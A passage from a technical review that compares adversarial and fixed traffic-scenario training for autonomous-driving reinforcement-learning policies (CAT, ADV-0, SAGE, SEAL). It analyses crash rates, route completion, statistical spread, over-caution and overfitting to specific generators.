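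A smaller gap can result from worse performance in training, so it does not always mean better generalisation. A policy that scores 60 in training and 45 in testing has a gap of 15 points, while one that scores 48 and 42 has a gap of only 6 but drives worse in new scenes. In Procgen, Garcin and colleagues found that the sampler that favoured the levels hardest to identify produced the smallest gap of all the samplers they tried, and also the lowest test scores.

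ADV-0 probably avoided this problem, since its policies also did better on the test scenes. Their average return over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic was 46.1 with an adaptive generator and 42.7 with a frozen one.

But both of those generators choose attacks against the current policy, so we can learn little about fixed sets from comparing them. The cause is also uncertain. A learning generator's proposals change throughout training, and that extra variety could reduce overfitting even if the changes were unrelated to the policy's weaknesses. Researchers could test this by training a policy with a generator that changes by the same amount but follows another policy's weaknesses. If the gap narrowed just as much, variety would explain the improvement.

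## Experiments comparing regenerated scenarios with fixed ones

Zhang and colleagues compared fixed and regenerated attacks when they introduced CAT in 2023. They trained four groups of policies from scratch on the same 400 scenes with the TD3 learning algorithm, changing only the traffic. The first group trained on plain log replay, the second on attacks CAT generated before training began, and the third on attacks CAT generated during training against the current policy. The fourth group faced a hand-written rule that puts the adversary in the ego vehicle's way.

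They then tested every policy in 100 other scenes, with the recorded traffic and again with CAT attacks aimed at the policy under test.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completion, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 19.89% | 72.91% | 43.33% | 63.48% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.61% | 62.42% | 30.31% | 56.68% |
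| CAT attacks made before training | 17.15% | 68.89% | 36.96% | 63.48% |
| CAT attacks made during training | 13.43% | 72.47% | 28.15% | 67.62% |

Policies trained with regenerated attacks had lower crash rates than those trained on fixed CAT attacks, by 3.7 percentage points in recorded traffic and 8.8 points under attack. They also covered more of the route in recorded traffic, so timid driving doesn't explain the difference. The reported spread of these crash rates is between 0.9 and 1.8 points, so the gap under attack is well outside it and the gap in recorded traffic less clearly so. In both tests, the fixed attacks gave about 42% of the improvement over log replay that regeneration gave.

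The table lists the same route completion under attack for log replay and for the fixed CAT attacks, 63.48% with a spread of 1.46 points. Two sets of policies are very unlikely to match so exactly, so this is probably a copying error. Because either row could be wrong, this figure can't be used to compare the two.

### Whom the fixed attacks were aimed at

Zhang and colleagues aimed the fixed attacks at the recorded human driver and the regenerated ones at the policy in training. The experiment therefore changed both when CAT generated the attacks and which driver they targeted.

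Attacks aimed at a human driver depend on that driver's timing, so they can miss a policy that drives faster or slower. When Zhang and colleagues used predictions of human driving to aim attacks at a trained policy, its crash rate rose by only five percentage points, so many of the fixed attacks may have missed for this reason.

The fixed set probably also contained far fewer different attacks. The human's path never changes, so CAT's formula has one best attack per scene, or 400 in all. Regeneration can produce different attack paths as the policy changes, up to 32 per scene, and part of its advantage could come from this greater variety.

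The test under attack also favored regeneration. It used paths aimed at a learned policy, and only the regeneration group had trained on such paths, though both groups' training paths came from the same traffic model. The test in recorded traffic doesn't have this problem, and the gap there was 3.7 points.

The rule-based attacks are a second fixed set to compare with regeneration. The rule fits a smooth curve through a mix of points from the ego vehicle's planned route and the adversary's recorded path, and the planned route is the same whichever policy is driving. Policies trained on these attacks crashed only 2.2 percentage points more often than policies trained with regeneration, both in recorded traffic and under attack. The spread was 2.0 to 3.3 percentage points, so that difference could be chance. But the policies trained on the rule-based attacks drove much more cautiously and covered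 10 to 11 percentage points less of the route.

Policies trained on the two fixed sets differed by 6.7 points in crash rate under attack, three times the gap between the rule-based set and regeneration. Much of regeneration's measured advantage therefore depends on which fixed set it is compared with.

### CAT against log replay in later experiments

Three studies from 2026 trained new policies with CAT to compare with their own methods. None repeated the test against CAT attacks made before training, but all included log replay. The last column uses CAT's attacks, except for Mei and colleagues, who describe their test scenes only as adversarial.

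| Study | Crash rate after log replay | Crash rate after CAT | Fall in ordinary scenes | Fall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.9% | 13.4% | 6.5 points | 15.2 points |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 20.9% | 18.3% | 2.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Mei and colleagues | 18.7% | 16.0% | 2.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Ye and colleagues, Waymo scenes | 18.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 points | – |

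CAT helped in every comparison, but in ordinary scenes the later studies found less than half of the original improvement. Their crash rates fell by two to three percentage points, which is only two or three crashes in about 100 test scenes, so each later result is weak evidence by itself. Mei and colleagues, for example, report a spread of 2.7 points for log replay, as large as the improvement. Together, the later results suggest a real but modest benefit.

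The three later studies are not independent. Jian Sun of Tongji University co-authored all three, and Wei Ma of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University co-authored two. All three used MetaDrive and about 400 Waymo scenes for training, and many of the scenes may be the same. An unnoticed problem in the simulator or the choice of scenes could therefore affect every row of the table.

The learning algorithm explains some of the difference from the original result. The ADV-0 figures are averages over six algorithms, and CAT's effect on the crash rate in ordinary scenes ranged from a fall of 5.0 points with TD3 to a rise of 1.7 points with GRPO. With TD3, which Zhang et al. used, CAT also lowered the crash rate under its own attacks by 11.2 points. These TD3 results are fairly close to the original ones. But Mei et al. and Ye et al. also used TD3, and their improvements were small.

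The number of laser beams a policy uses to detect other cars may also matter. Zhang and colleagues gave their policies 72, while the ADV-0 experiments and those of Ye and colleagues used 30. If the beams are evenly spaced around the car, neighbouring beams are about five metres apart at a distance of 25 metres with 30 beams, and about two metres apart with 72. Another car can fit in a five-metre gap, and a policy can't learn to react early to a car it doesn't detect. None of the studies tested whether using fewer beams reduces the benefit of adversarial training.

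### ADV-0 across six learning algorithms

The ADV-0 experiments compare five kinds of training traffic: log replay, a rule-based adversary, CAT, ADV-0 with a frozen generator, and ADV-0 with a generator that keeps learning. For each kind, the researchers trained policies with six algorithms and five random seeds. They tested the policies in recorded traffic and against rule-based, CAT, ADV-0 and SAGE attacks. SAGE is the generator from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*.

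The table gives crash rates averaged over the five tests. SAC, like TD3, is an algorithm that reuses stored experience. The two "Lag" versions treat safety violations as a separate quantity to keep low.

| Learning algorithm | Log replay | Rule-based | CAT | ADV-0, frozen generator | ADV-0, learning generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8% | 28.6% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 23.5% |
| PPO | 35.4% | 27.0% | 28.8% | 25.4% | 24.8% |
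| PPO-Lag | 32.3% | 30.1% | 27.7% | 25.3% | 23.6% |
| SAC | 31.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| SAC-Lag | 30.7% | 27.5% | 27.8% | 24.8% | 23.9% |
| TD3 | 34.4% | 30.6% | 28.1% | 31.4% | 25.5% |
| **Average** | **32.0%** | **28.7%** | **27.9%** | **25.8%** | **24.0%** |

Route completion rose in the same order, from 64.4% for log replay to 71.0% for the learning generator, so the safer policies were not simply driving less.

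#### Are the gaps larger than chance?

For a given algorithm and test, crash rates varied by about two to four points between random seeds. That is more than most of the gaps between neighbouring columns. But each average in the bottom row rests on 30 policies, and an average of 30 varies much less than a single run. If s₁ and s₂ are the typical spreads between seeds for two kinds of traffic, the standard error of the difference between their averages, a measure of how far chance typically shifts it, is roughly

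$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{30}}$$

| Change in training traffic | Fall in average crash rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay to rule-based | 3.3 points | 0.7 |
| Rule-based to CAT | 0.8 points | 0.7 |
| CAT to ADV-0 with a frozen generator | 2.1 points | 0.8 |
| Frozen to learning generator | 1.8 points | 0.7 |

Every kind of attack improved on log replay. The step from rule-based attacks to CAT is too small to distinguish from chance, but the next two steps are each about two and a half standard errors. These standard errors account for randomness in training but not for the choice of test scenes.

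The comparison between rule-based attacks and CAT is the only one here between fixed adversarial scenarios and regenerated ones, if the rule ignores how the policy drives, as Zhang and colleagues' rule does. CAT did better with four algorithms and worse with PPO and SAC-Lag. Even against CAT's own attacks, policies trained with CAT crashed about as often (31.3%) as those trained on rule-based attacks (31.1%). CAT's clearest advantage was in route completion, 67.6% compared with 65.0%.

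CAT and ADV-0 with a frozen generator both select attacks against the current policy, so the gap between them can't come from regeneration. The main difference is that CAT selects attacks likely to cause a collision, while ADV-0 selects attacks that give the policy a low return.

#### Letting the generator learn

With every algorithm, policies trained against the learning generator had a lower average crash rate than those trained against the frozen one, which would be unlikely if the generator's learning had no effect. But the size of the average benefit depends heavily on TD3, where the crash rate was 5.9 points lower, compared with an average of 1.0 point lower for the other five algorithms. Results for TD3 with the frozen generator also varied unusually widely between seeds, by 5.9 points on average, so that one combination may have made the overall gap look larger than it usually is.

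In ordinary traffic, TD3 policies trained with the learning generator crashed in 18.7% of recorded scenes, compared with 16.0% for both CAT and the frozen generator. This difference could be chance, since the spread between seeds was about three percentage points. Still, the generator's extra training had no visible benefit for TD3 in these scenes.

The researchers also tested the policies from both versions of ADV-0 against both versions of the adversary. The table gives the average return, so higher numbers are better for the driving policy.

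| Policy trained with | Tested against the frozen generator | Tested against the learning generator |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Learning generator | 44.6 | 43.5 |

Both kinds of policy earned less against the trained adversary, so training made it stronger. The choice of training traffic had a larger effect, since policies trained with the learning generator earned more against the stronger adversary than the other policies earned against the weaker one. The spread between seeds was 0.8 to 1.9 points, so the differences between policies are more reliable than those between adversaries.

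The results against the frozen generator are identical to those in the paper's main comparison, so the ADV-0 attacks in that comparison must also have come from the frozen version. This makes the result for the learning generator more convincing, because policies trained against it had a crash rate of 28.9%, compared with 31.7% for policies trained against the frozen version, even though the attacks were more like those the frozen version produced in training.

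#### Fine-tuning existing planners

ADV-0 also improved PlanTF and SMART, two neural networks that had already learned to plan paths by imitating human drivers. Averaged over the same five tests, the crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. In recorded traffic, the rates fell by only 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points.

The experiments compare each planner before and after fine-tuning, but include no version fine-tuned on log replay or on a fixed set of scenarios. The planners had previously learned only by imitation, so training in a simulator, where their mistakes had consequences, may have improved them however the other cars behaved. The results show that the method works for more than one kind of driving system, but not how much of the gain comes from the adversary.

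### A fixed schedule that outscored CAT

Ye and colleagues report that a fixed schedule beat regeneration. After 300,000 training steps, policies trained on their preset six-stage schedule scored 82.71 out of 100 on average over five random seeds. Policies trained with CAT scored 80.09, and policies trained on log replay scored 78.62.

The schedule's difficulty rises and falls rather than steadily increasing. Training starts with dense traffic, then moves to smooth, well-spaced traffic. From step 75,000 to step 150,000, the traffic is fast and dense, with abrupt movements. The next 100,000 steps use sparse traffic on roads with more complicated edges. The last 50,000 steps are calm, with slow, widely spaced cars followed by smooth, steady traffic, whereas an adversary would normally keep the scenarios hard until the end.

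The score combines results from 100 Waymo scenes and 83 scenes from nuScenes, another public collection of recorded driving. All six measures are percentages:

$$\text{score}=40+0.36S_W-0.15C_W-0.09O_W+0.24S_N-0.10C_N-0.06O_N$$

S is the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle succeeds, C the share in which it collides and O the share in which it leaves the road. The subscripts stand for Waymo and nuScenes. Applying the weights to each difference shows where the schedule gained its advantage:

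| Measure | Fixed schedule | CAT | Effect on the schedule's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, Waymo | 85.40% | 81.60% | +1.37 |
| Collisions, Waymo | 13.20% | 16.20% | +0.45 |
| Off the road, Waymo | 1.60% | 2.00% | +0.04 |
| Success, nuScenes | 69.16% | 66.51% | +0.64 |
| Collisions, nuScenes | 21.93% | 20.00% | −0.19 |
| Off the road, nuScenes | 5.30% | 10.60% | +0.32 |

On the Waymo scenes, policies trained with the schedule succeeded more often largely because they collided less. On nuScenes they collided slightly more often than those trained with CAT and did better mainly because they left the road less often, which fits the schedule's long stage on road layout. The lead of 2.62 points is about three standard errors. The differences in collision rate are less certain, particularly on nuScenes, where the schedule's rate varied by almost five points between seeds.

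#### What went into the schedule

Finding the schedule took far more training than using it. The search ran for 12 generations of 10 candidates, each combining a driving policy with a description of the traffic, such as its density, speed and typical time to collision. Ye and colleagues trained each policy for 25,000 steps in its own traffic, scored it and used the best candidates to produce the next generation, which inherited their trained policies. They then averaged the most successful traffic descriptions into a six-stage schedule.

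The search used 12 × 10 × 25,000 = 3.0 million training steps, ten times as many as a single policy's training. CAT received no comparable tuning. A search of the same size could have adjusted, for instance, how often CAT attacks or how many past runs it stores.

The search also selected candidates using the same scoring formula as the final test. The scenes used for selection were separate from the test scenes, but half of them came from nuScenes. The schedule was therefore tailored to the formula's mix of success, collisions and road-keeping on these two datasets, while CAT's attacks aim only at collisions. The researchers say that the nuScenes result does not measure performance on an entirely unfamiliar dataset.

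A developer who trains many policies can divide the search's steps among them. With ten policies, the total is 600,000 steps per policy, still less than the million common in other experiments, provided the schedule also suits each new policy. Ye and colleagues have tested it only with TD3 in MetaDrive, and list whether it transfers to other algorithms and simulators as an open question.

#### The short training budget

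CAT may have been at a disadvantage because training stopped after 300,000 steps. With nine-second episodes, the policy gets about eight passes through each of the 400 scenes in that time. CAT stores five runs per scene, so much of the training was over before it had a full record of how the policy drove in each one. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with CAT needed about 950,000 steps to bring the crash rate in ordinary scenes below 16%.

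CAT's final crash rate on the Waymo scenes in the shorter experiment was 16.2%, almost the same as the 16.0% that Mei and colleagues measured after a million steps. The test scenes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that CAT would have improved greatly with more training. It is also unclear how the fixed schedule would perform in a longer run, because its stages end at step 300,000.

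The same study also compared CAT with a simpler method that avoids the computationally intensive search. This conventional curriculum, which moves from easy to hard scenarios in three stages, scored 79.77, only 0.32 points below CAT and well within the variation between seeds. Its collision rate on the Waymo scenes was slightly lower than CAT's, at 15.2%. In these experiments, CAT did not clearly beat even an ordinary curriculum.

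#### Fixed training with adaptive origins

The schedule's success doesn't mean that adversarial scenarios or adaptation are useless. Its scenario pool included 658 attacks that CAT had made and 1,510 variations that TrafficGen, a model that generates new vehicle positions and movements, had produced. CAT's training used only attacks on the 400 original scenes, so the schedule could also draw on more varied traffic.

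The search was also adaptive, because at every generation it favoured the traffic that had produced the best policies so far. The best policy from the search itself scored 83.98, higher than the fixed schedule's average over five ordinary runs, but it was selected from a large number of competing policies.

The researchers also replaced the search with random selection from the same pool at each stage. The score was 71.78, below the average for plain log replay. This was a single run, but it suggests that the choice and order of the scenarios mattered, not just their variety.

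The result is a counterexample to the claim that regenerating scenarios always works better than training fixed in advance. But it covers only one frozen generator, CAT, and one schedule, which took millions of steps to find. The comparison did not include ADV-0's learning generator.

### A fairer fixed set

None of these four studies compares regenerated scenarios with an equally large fixed set that targets a trained policy. The closest result is in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, where training with a generator tuned only against the initial policy led to a higher crash rate than log replay did (37.8% compared with 34.4%). But the initial policy had presumably learned little about driving, so it was a poor target.

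A better experiment would use CAT's traffic model throughout and change one thing at a time:

| Training traffic | Driver the attacks target | Different attacks per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Small set aimed at the human | Recorded human | One |
| Small set aimed at trained policies | Policies that have finished training | One |
| Large set aimed at trained policies | Policies that have finished training | As many as regeneration uses |
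| Regeneration | Current policy | As many as CAT chooses |

Comparing the two small sets would measure the effect of the attacks' target, and comparing the small and large sets aimed at trained policies would measure the effect of having more attacks. Any remaining advantage for regeneration over the large set would come from making attacks for the current policy.

The researchers would need to count how many different paths CAT uses in each scene during a normal run. It may repeat the same few, in which case the large set wouldn't have to be very large. They would also need several trained policies as targets, because a single finished policy drives much the same way every time and CAT would generate only a few different attacks against it.

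Regeneration changes the attacks gradually, and that order might help whether or not the attacks are tailored to the current policy. To test this, researchers could record every scenario from one CAT run and replay the sequence to train a new policy with a different random seed. The new policy would then face attacks that CAT had generated against the first one. If it learned to drive just as well, adapting to each individual policy would be unnecessary, and a recording of one good run could serve as a reusable fixed schedule.

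A million-step CAT run takes about four hours on the hardware used in the ADV-0 experiments, so training the four kinds of policy with five seeds each would take only about 80 hours, plus the time to prepare the fixed sets. Testing would need more scenes than usual. At a crash rate of 15%, using 2,000 scenes instead of 100 would cut the sampling error to 0.8 percentage points, and the Waymo dataset could easily supply that many. The tests should also include attacks from a generator that none of the policies had trained against.

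## Overfitting to unrealistic adversaries

A policy can crash less in adversarial tests without having become a better driver. It may have learned patterns specific to the generator it trained against, such as where that generator's cars tend to cut in, and do no better against any other. Or it may have learned to guard against maneuvers that real drivers almost never make, and slow down whenever another car is near. Cross-testing, or testing a policy on attacks from generators it did not train against, reveals overfitting to one generator. Excessive caution shows up as lower average speed and route completion, even in ordinary traffic.

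A policy can learn to be too cautious for real roads because that caution scores best in the training traffic. For example, a 60-metre route might give 70 points for a clean run and 20 for a crash after 25 metres. On the way, the ego vehicle has to pass a car that sometimes turns into its side without warning. Crawling past is always safe but leaves time for only 45 metres, which scores 45 points. If the car turns in a share q of episodes, driving normally scores 70 − 50q points on average, so crawling is better once q exceeds one half. An adversary can push q that high in training. On a real road, where q might be 1 in 10,000, crawling past would score about 25 points less on average than driving normally.

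The policy crawls in this example because the attack gives no warning. If the other car first drifted towards the lane line, the policy could drive normally and brake only when it detected the drift. Human drivers usually give a sign like this, but a generator optimized only to cause collisions isn't rewarded for giving one. Mei and colleagues name unavoidable crashes as another cause of over-caution.

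### How SAGE separates map rules from preferences

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* introduces SAGE, a generator designed to make attacks both dangerous and plausible. SAGE starts from the same pretrained forecasting model as CAT and learns from pairs of paths using the same kind of loss as ADV-0, but it has its own way of deciding which path in a pair is better.

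If a single score adds points for danger and subtracts penalties for odd driving and for breaking the rules of the map, enough danger can outweigh the penalty for any violation. For example, a path across the pavement might earn 8 points for causing an early collision and lose 5 for breaking the map rules. Its total of 3 would beat a legal near miss worth 0.5.

SAGE instead treats the map as a yes-or-no condition. A path fails if the car touches an impassable line, such as the edge of the road, or hits a bystander's vehicle. Any path that passes beats any path that fails. SAGE compares scores only among paths that pass:

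$$\text{score}=w\,R_{danger}-(1-w)\,P_{realism}$$

The danger reward R gives up to 10 points for a collision, with earlier collisions scoring higher, and at most 1 point for a near miss. P is a penalty for implausible movement, and w sets the balance between R and P. SAGE forms up to eight pairs from each group of 32 candidate paths, skipping pairs of legal paths whose scores are within 0.2 of each other.

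When the researchers removed the map condition, the average penalty for crossing lines rose from 1.08 to 11.65. With an ordinary weighted penalty, it was 1.49. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any penalty for violations, and the strict separation added a little more.

#### Blending a realistic and an aggressive generator

The researchers tune two copies of the forecasting model, an aggressive one with w = 0.9 and a realistic one with w = 0.1. They then blend the two networks' parameters θ:

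$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{realistic}+\lambda\,\theta_{aggressive}$$

At λ = 0.5, the resulting network is halfway between the two copies and generates its own paths. Averaging the copies' paths is riskier, because if one copy steers left around a parked van and the other steers right, the average path goes through the van.

Blending parameters works only if the networks in between also perform well. That is plausible here because both copies started from the same model and tuning changed their parameters only slightly. The paper proves that the loss from blending is at most proportional to the square of the distance between the two sets of parameters, assuming the reward has a smooth, single peak around them. That assumption does not hold for neural networks in general. In practice, the generator became steadily more dangerous as the researchers turned up its aggressiveness.

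During policy training, the aggressiveness setting rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The share of episodes with an attack rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point and then stays there. Early training therefore uses mostly recorded traffic and milder attacks. If the share rises steadily, about 70% of all training episodes contain an attack.

### How implausible the attacks are

The researchers aimed each generator at the replayed human driver and measured the adversary's movements. Lower penalties are better.

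| Generator | Attacks that cause a crash | Behaviour penalty | Physics penalty | Line-crossing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100.0% | 2.80 | 5.61 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 8.94 | 3.14 | 9.08 |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 3.02 | 2.42 | 11.61 |
| SAGE, aggressiveness 0 | 16.3% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, aggressiveness 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.48 | 2.06 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, aggressiveness 1 | 76.2% | 1.43 | 2.48 | 1.08 |

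The paper's settings list a penalty of 50 for crossing a solid line. If each scene with a crossing incurs that penalty once, the line-crossing figures correspond to CAT's car crossing a line in about 18% of scenes and SAGE's in about 2%.

The behaviour penalty measures strange turning:

$$P_{behaviour}=5\ln\!\left(1+e^{|\Delta\psi|-\pi}\right)+\frac{3}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|\omega_t|}{s_t+\epsilon}$$

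Δψ is the car's total change of heading, ω its rate of turning, s its speed, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Driving straight scores about 0.2. The sum penalises cars that spin on the spot most heavily. A car turning at a steady 0.5 radians per second adds 0.15 to the penalty at 10 metres per second, but about 15 at 0.1 metres per second. CAT's average of 8.94 could therefore come from a minority of scenes in which the car turns while nearly stationary, even if it drives fairly normally in the rest.

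The comparison favours SAGE because the researchers tuned it to reduce this same behaviour penalty, using the same scenes in which they measured the results. CAT's acceleration and speed were slightly closer to those of recorded traffic, a measure that SAGE was not tuned for. The researchers acknowledge this and interpret SAGE's attacks as rare but coherent manoeuvres.

CAT's odd turning and lane discipline are well documented, but how its realism compares with that of other generators depends on the measure. Stoler and colleagues, who developed SEAL, compared the adversary's turning, acceleration and off-road rates with those in the recordings. The distance from the recordings was 0.108 for SEAL, 0.167 for CAT and 0.401 for GOOSE, a generator that bends the adversary's recorded path. SEAL is more realistic than CAT by this measure, yet it has the worst line-crossing penalty in the table.

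### Fewer crashes at lower speed

To find out what driving policies learn from such attacks, the SAGE researchers trained them on four kinds of traffic and tested them in 70 other scenes, once with SAGE's attacks at full aggressiveness and once with the recorded traffic. The paper gives average speed without a unit.

| Training traffic | Crash rate, SAGE attacks | Route completion, SAGE attacks | Speed, SAGE attacks | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Speed, recorded traffic |
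|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 44% | 62% | 8.77 | 23% | 72% | 9.03 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 50% | 5.99 | 13% | 63% | 6.00 |
| CAT | 37% | 58% | 6.85 | 18% | 67% | 7.21 |
| SAGE | 31% | 69% | 8.98 | 16% | 77% | 9.27 |

Policies trained with CAT crashed less often under SAGE's attacks than those trained on log replay, but they drove 22% slower and covered less of the route. They were also 20% slower in recorded traffic without attacks. Policies trained on rule-based attacks were slower still, by about a third.

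A policy that covers less road has fewer chances to crash. Dividing the crash rate by route completion gives a rough number of crashes per full route. Under SAGE's attacks, this is 0.71 for log replay and 0.64 for CAT, so CAT's improvement over log replay shrinks from 16% to 10%. The improvement from rule-based training shrinks from 25% to 7%.

In recorded traffic, the slow policies keep more of their advantage. Policies trained on rule-based attacks had the lowest crash rate, and per route driven they were as safe as those trained with SAGE. Slow driving prevents crashes, but the car often fails to reach its destination in time.

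Rule-based attacks had the same effect in the original CAT experiments, where Zhang and colleagues called the resulting policies "over-conservative". In recorded traffic, those policies crashed only 8% less per route than policies trained on log replay, while policies trained with CAT crashed 32% less.

The caution probably arises because the rule sends the adversary onto the ego vehicle's planned route, so the policy learns that the road ahead is likely to be blocked. The rule also ignores what a car can physically do. SAGE reports a physics penalty of 114 for the rule against a trained policy, compared with 3 for CAT.

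#### Does CAT reliably cause over-caution?

Four studies report route completion in recorded traffic after training with CAT:

| Study | Log replay | Rule-based attacks | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72.9% | 62.4% | 72.5% |
| *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* | 72% | 63% | 67% |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 69.2% | 68.2% | 72.0% |
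| Mei and colleagues | 73.7% | – | 75.7% |

Only the SAGE experiments show a clear loss for CAT. In the two most recent studies, CAT slightly increased route completion, and Mei and colleagues found the same under attack (67.7% compared with 65.8%). The last three studies share many researchers and all used MetaDrive and Waymo scenes, so the disagreement probably comes from details of training. One possible cause is the schedule, since the ADV-0 experiments introduced CAT's attacks gradually, while the SAGE paper describes a gradual schedule only for SAGE.

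CAT's strange paths therefore don't always make a policy overly cautious. The evidence against the rule-based attacks is stronger, though the loss was about ten percentage points in two studies and only one point in the third.

### Cross-testing

The SAGE researchers also tested their policies on attacks from the other two generators:

| Training traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completion, CAT attacks | Crash rate, rule-based attacks | Route completion, rule-based attacks |
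|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 45.4% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 64.2% |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 56.9% | 29.3% | 55.6% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 63.3% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 67.8% | 33.4% | 65.5% |

Policies trained with CAT crashed least on CAT's attacks, and policies trained on rule-based attacks crashed least on those. CAT's lead over SAGE on CAT's attacks is less than one crash in 70 scenes, so it means little by itself. The contrast between CAT and rule-based training is more informative.

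Rule-based training produces slow policies that crash less almost everywhere, so the fair comparison is how its lead over CAT changes from test to test. In recorded traffic and under SAGE's attacks, which neither group had trained on, the rule-based group crashed 4 to 5 percentage points less often than the CAT group. Its lead grew to almost 10 points on rule-based attacks, but it fell 5 points behind on CAT's attacks. Each group gained about 5 to 10 points when tested against the generator it had trained against. An experimenter who tested only on CAT's attacks, or only on rule-based ones, would have concluded that the matching training method was safer.

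Policies trained with SAGE came second in both of these tests and had the highest route completion in every test. They avoided most of the performance drop that comes from facing an unfamiliar adversary. The paper attributes this to the range of aggressiveness they encountered in training.

#### Studies without a home advantage

The larger cross-test in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, averaged over six learning algorithms, does not show this pattern. Policies trained with CAT crashed less on rule-based attacks than policies trained on those attacks, 26.1% compared with 27.9%, and the two groups crashed at about the same rate on CAT's attacks. The paper describes its baselines as often strong against their own attacks and weaker against others, but its averages don't support this for these two generators. With some learning algorithms, policies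 may still do better against the attacks they trained on, and averaging may hide this. The SAGE experiments used only one algorithm, TD3.

Results from a different simulator, CARLA, again show the opposite. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite the path of a nearby car. Against these attacks in three simulated towns, policies trained with CAT crashed in 50%, 73% and 47% of episodes, compared with 37%, 57% and 50% for policies from a method without an adversary. Over-caution can't explain the higher crash rates, because the CAT policies drove faster in both towns where they crashed more.

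Overfitting to CAT's attacks is one possible explanation, but these policies also crashed more often in ordinary traffic in the same two towns, so they may have been worse drivers in general. The comparison policies learned from a reward computed partly by a vision-language model, which may be another difference. The attacks came from the researchers' own generator, and the results come from three seeds. The experiment shows that CAT's benefit can vanish in a new setting, but it doesn't identify the cause.

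### Hard scenes from real recordings

Stoler and colleagues object to the common practice of testing a policy only on attacks from the generator that trained it. They tested policies against three generators and on two sets of 100 real recorded scenes that no generator had altered. One was the usual test set. The other contained scenes in which an automatic score ranked the movements of two interacting cars among the riskiest fifth in the Waymo data.

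Each table cell shows the crash rate, followed by the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle crossed a road edge or a yellow median line. Both are medians over four seeds.

| Test scenes | No adversary in training | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT attacks | 46% / 22% | 32% / 40% | 32% / 24% |
| SEAL attacks | 50% / 21% | 34% / 36% | 36% / 25% |
| GOOSE attacks | 37% / 23% | 27% / 39% | 27% / 27% |
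| Usual recordings | 21% / 28% | 15% / 36% | 15% / 27% |
| Hard recordings | 38% / 33% | 38% / 37% | 29% / 33% |

Training with CAT reduced crashes by 14 percentage points on CAT's own attacks, 16 on SEAL's and 10 on GOOSE's. The benefit carried over to both other generators, although SEAL proposes its paths with the same forecasting model as CAT. The policies had learned to survive generated attacks in general, but this made no difference to their crash rate in the hard recordings of real drivers.

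Policies can also crash less by leaving the road more often, as the second number in each cell shows. Against CAT's own attacks, CAT training cut crashes by 14 points but increased road departures by 18, and the rate of successful arrivals stayed at 32%. These policies had apparently learned to swerve. Leaving the road counts as a failure in this experiment, but a study that reported only crashes would have recorded a large gain in safety.

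In the hard recordings, the ego vehicle reached its destination in 38% of episodes after training with SEAL, 28% with no adversary, 24% with CAT and 19% with GOOSE. The gap between CAT and no adversary is four scenes out of 100, too few to show that CAT did harm. The order of the three generators matches Stoler and colleagues' ranking of their realism. This suggests that realism may help, but the generators differ in many other ways. For example, SEAL's adversary also reacts to the ego vehicle by choosing among one-second manoeuvres. It learned these "human-like" skills from simulated drives produced by a rule-based controller, not directly from human drivers.

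In one of the hard scenes, hesitation caused a crash. The recorded human merged safely into the lane on the right, and the policy trained with SEAL merged into a sufficient gap with a car following closely. A policy trained with CAT began to merge late and slowed down under pressure, and the car behind ran into it. That car was replaying its recorded movements and could not brake, though a real driver probably would have. Tests that replay recorded traffic can therefore exaggerate the danger of excessive caution.

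### Why regeneration does not prevent either failure

Generating new attacks against the current policy does not by itself prevent either failure. CAT does this in every adversarial episode, and policies trained with it have still shown both failures, though not in every experiment.

An adaptive generator changes its attacks to target the policy's current weaknesses, but the attacks all still come from one source. In CAT, every adversary follows a path chosen in advance and never brakes for the ego vehicle. A policy can exploit these regularities no matter how often the paths change. Training against several unrelated generators would address this more directly than generating new scenarios more often from one.

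Regeneration could even increase over-caution. CAT selects less likely paths once the policy can avoid the likely ones, so the policy may face its least realistic opponents late in training. A fixed set keeps the same mixture throughout. Tracking the policy's average speed in ordinary traffic during a CAT run would show whether over-caution increases.

SAGE and CAT both regenerate their attacks, so SAGE's advantage must come from something else. More plausible attacks and a gentler schedule are both good candidates, but the researchers changed them together. They tested the generator's parts separately only for their effect on attack quality, and did not train policies with SAGE at constant aggressiveness or with CAT on SAGE's schedule.

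The frequency of attacks seems to matter. Chen and colleagues varied it while keeping their generator the same. With one hard scenario for every two normal ones, the policy crashed in 50% of hard test episodes and 27% of normal ones. With one for every four, those rates fell to 27% and 20%. Reducing the frequency further brought no clear benefit. SAGE's policies did well even though nine in ten episodes contained an attack by the end, so the best frequency probably depends on how plausible the attacks are.

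## Unavoidable crashes and the requirement that a scenario be solvable

An adversary can most reliably lower a driving policy's return by making a crash unavoidable. The min-max objective rewards the adversary only for a low return, so it favours unavoidable crashes over ones the policy could learn to avoid.

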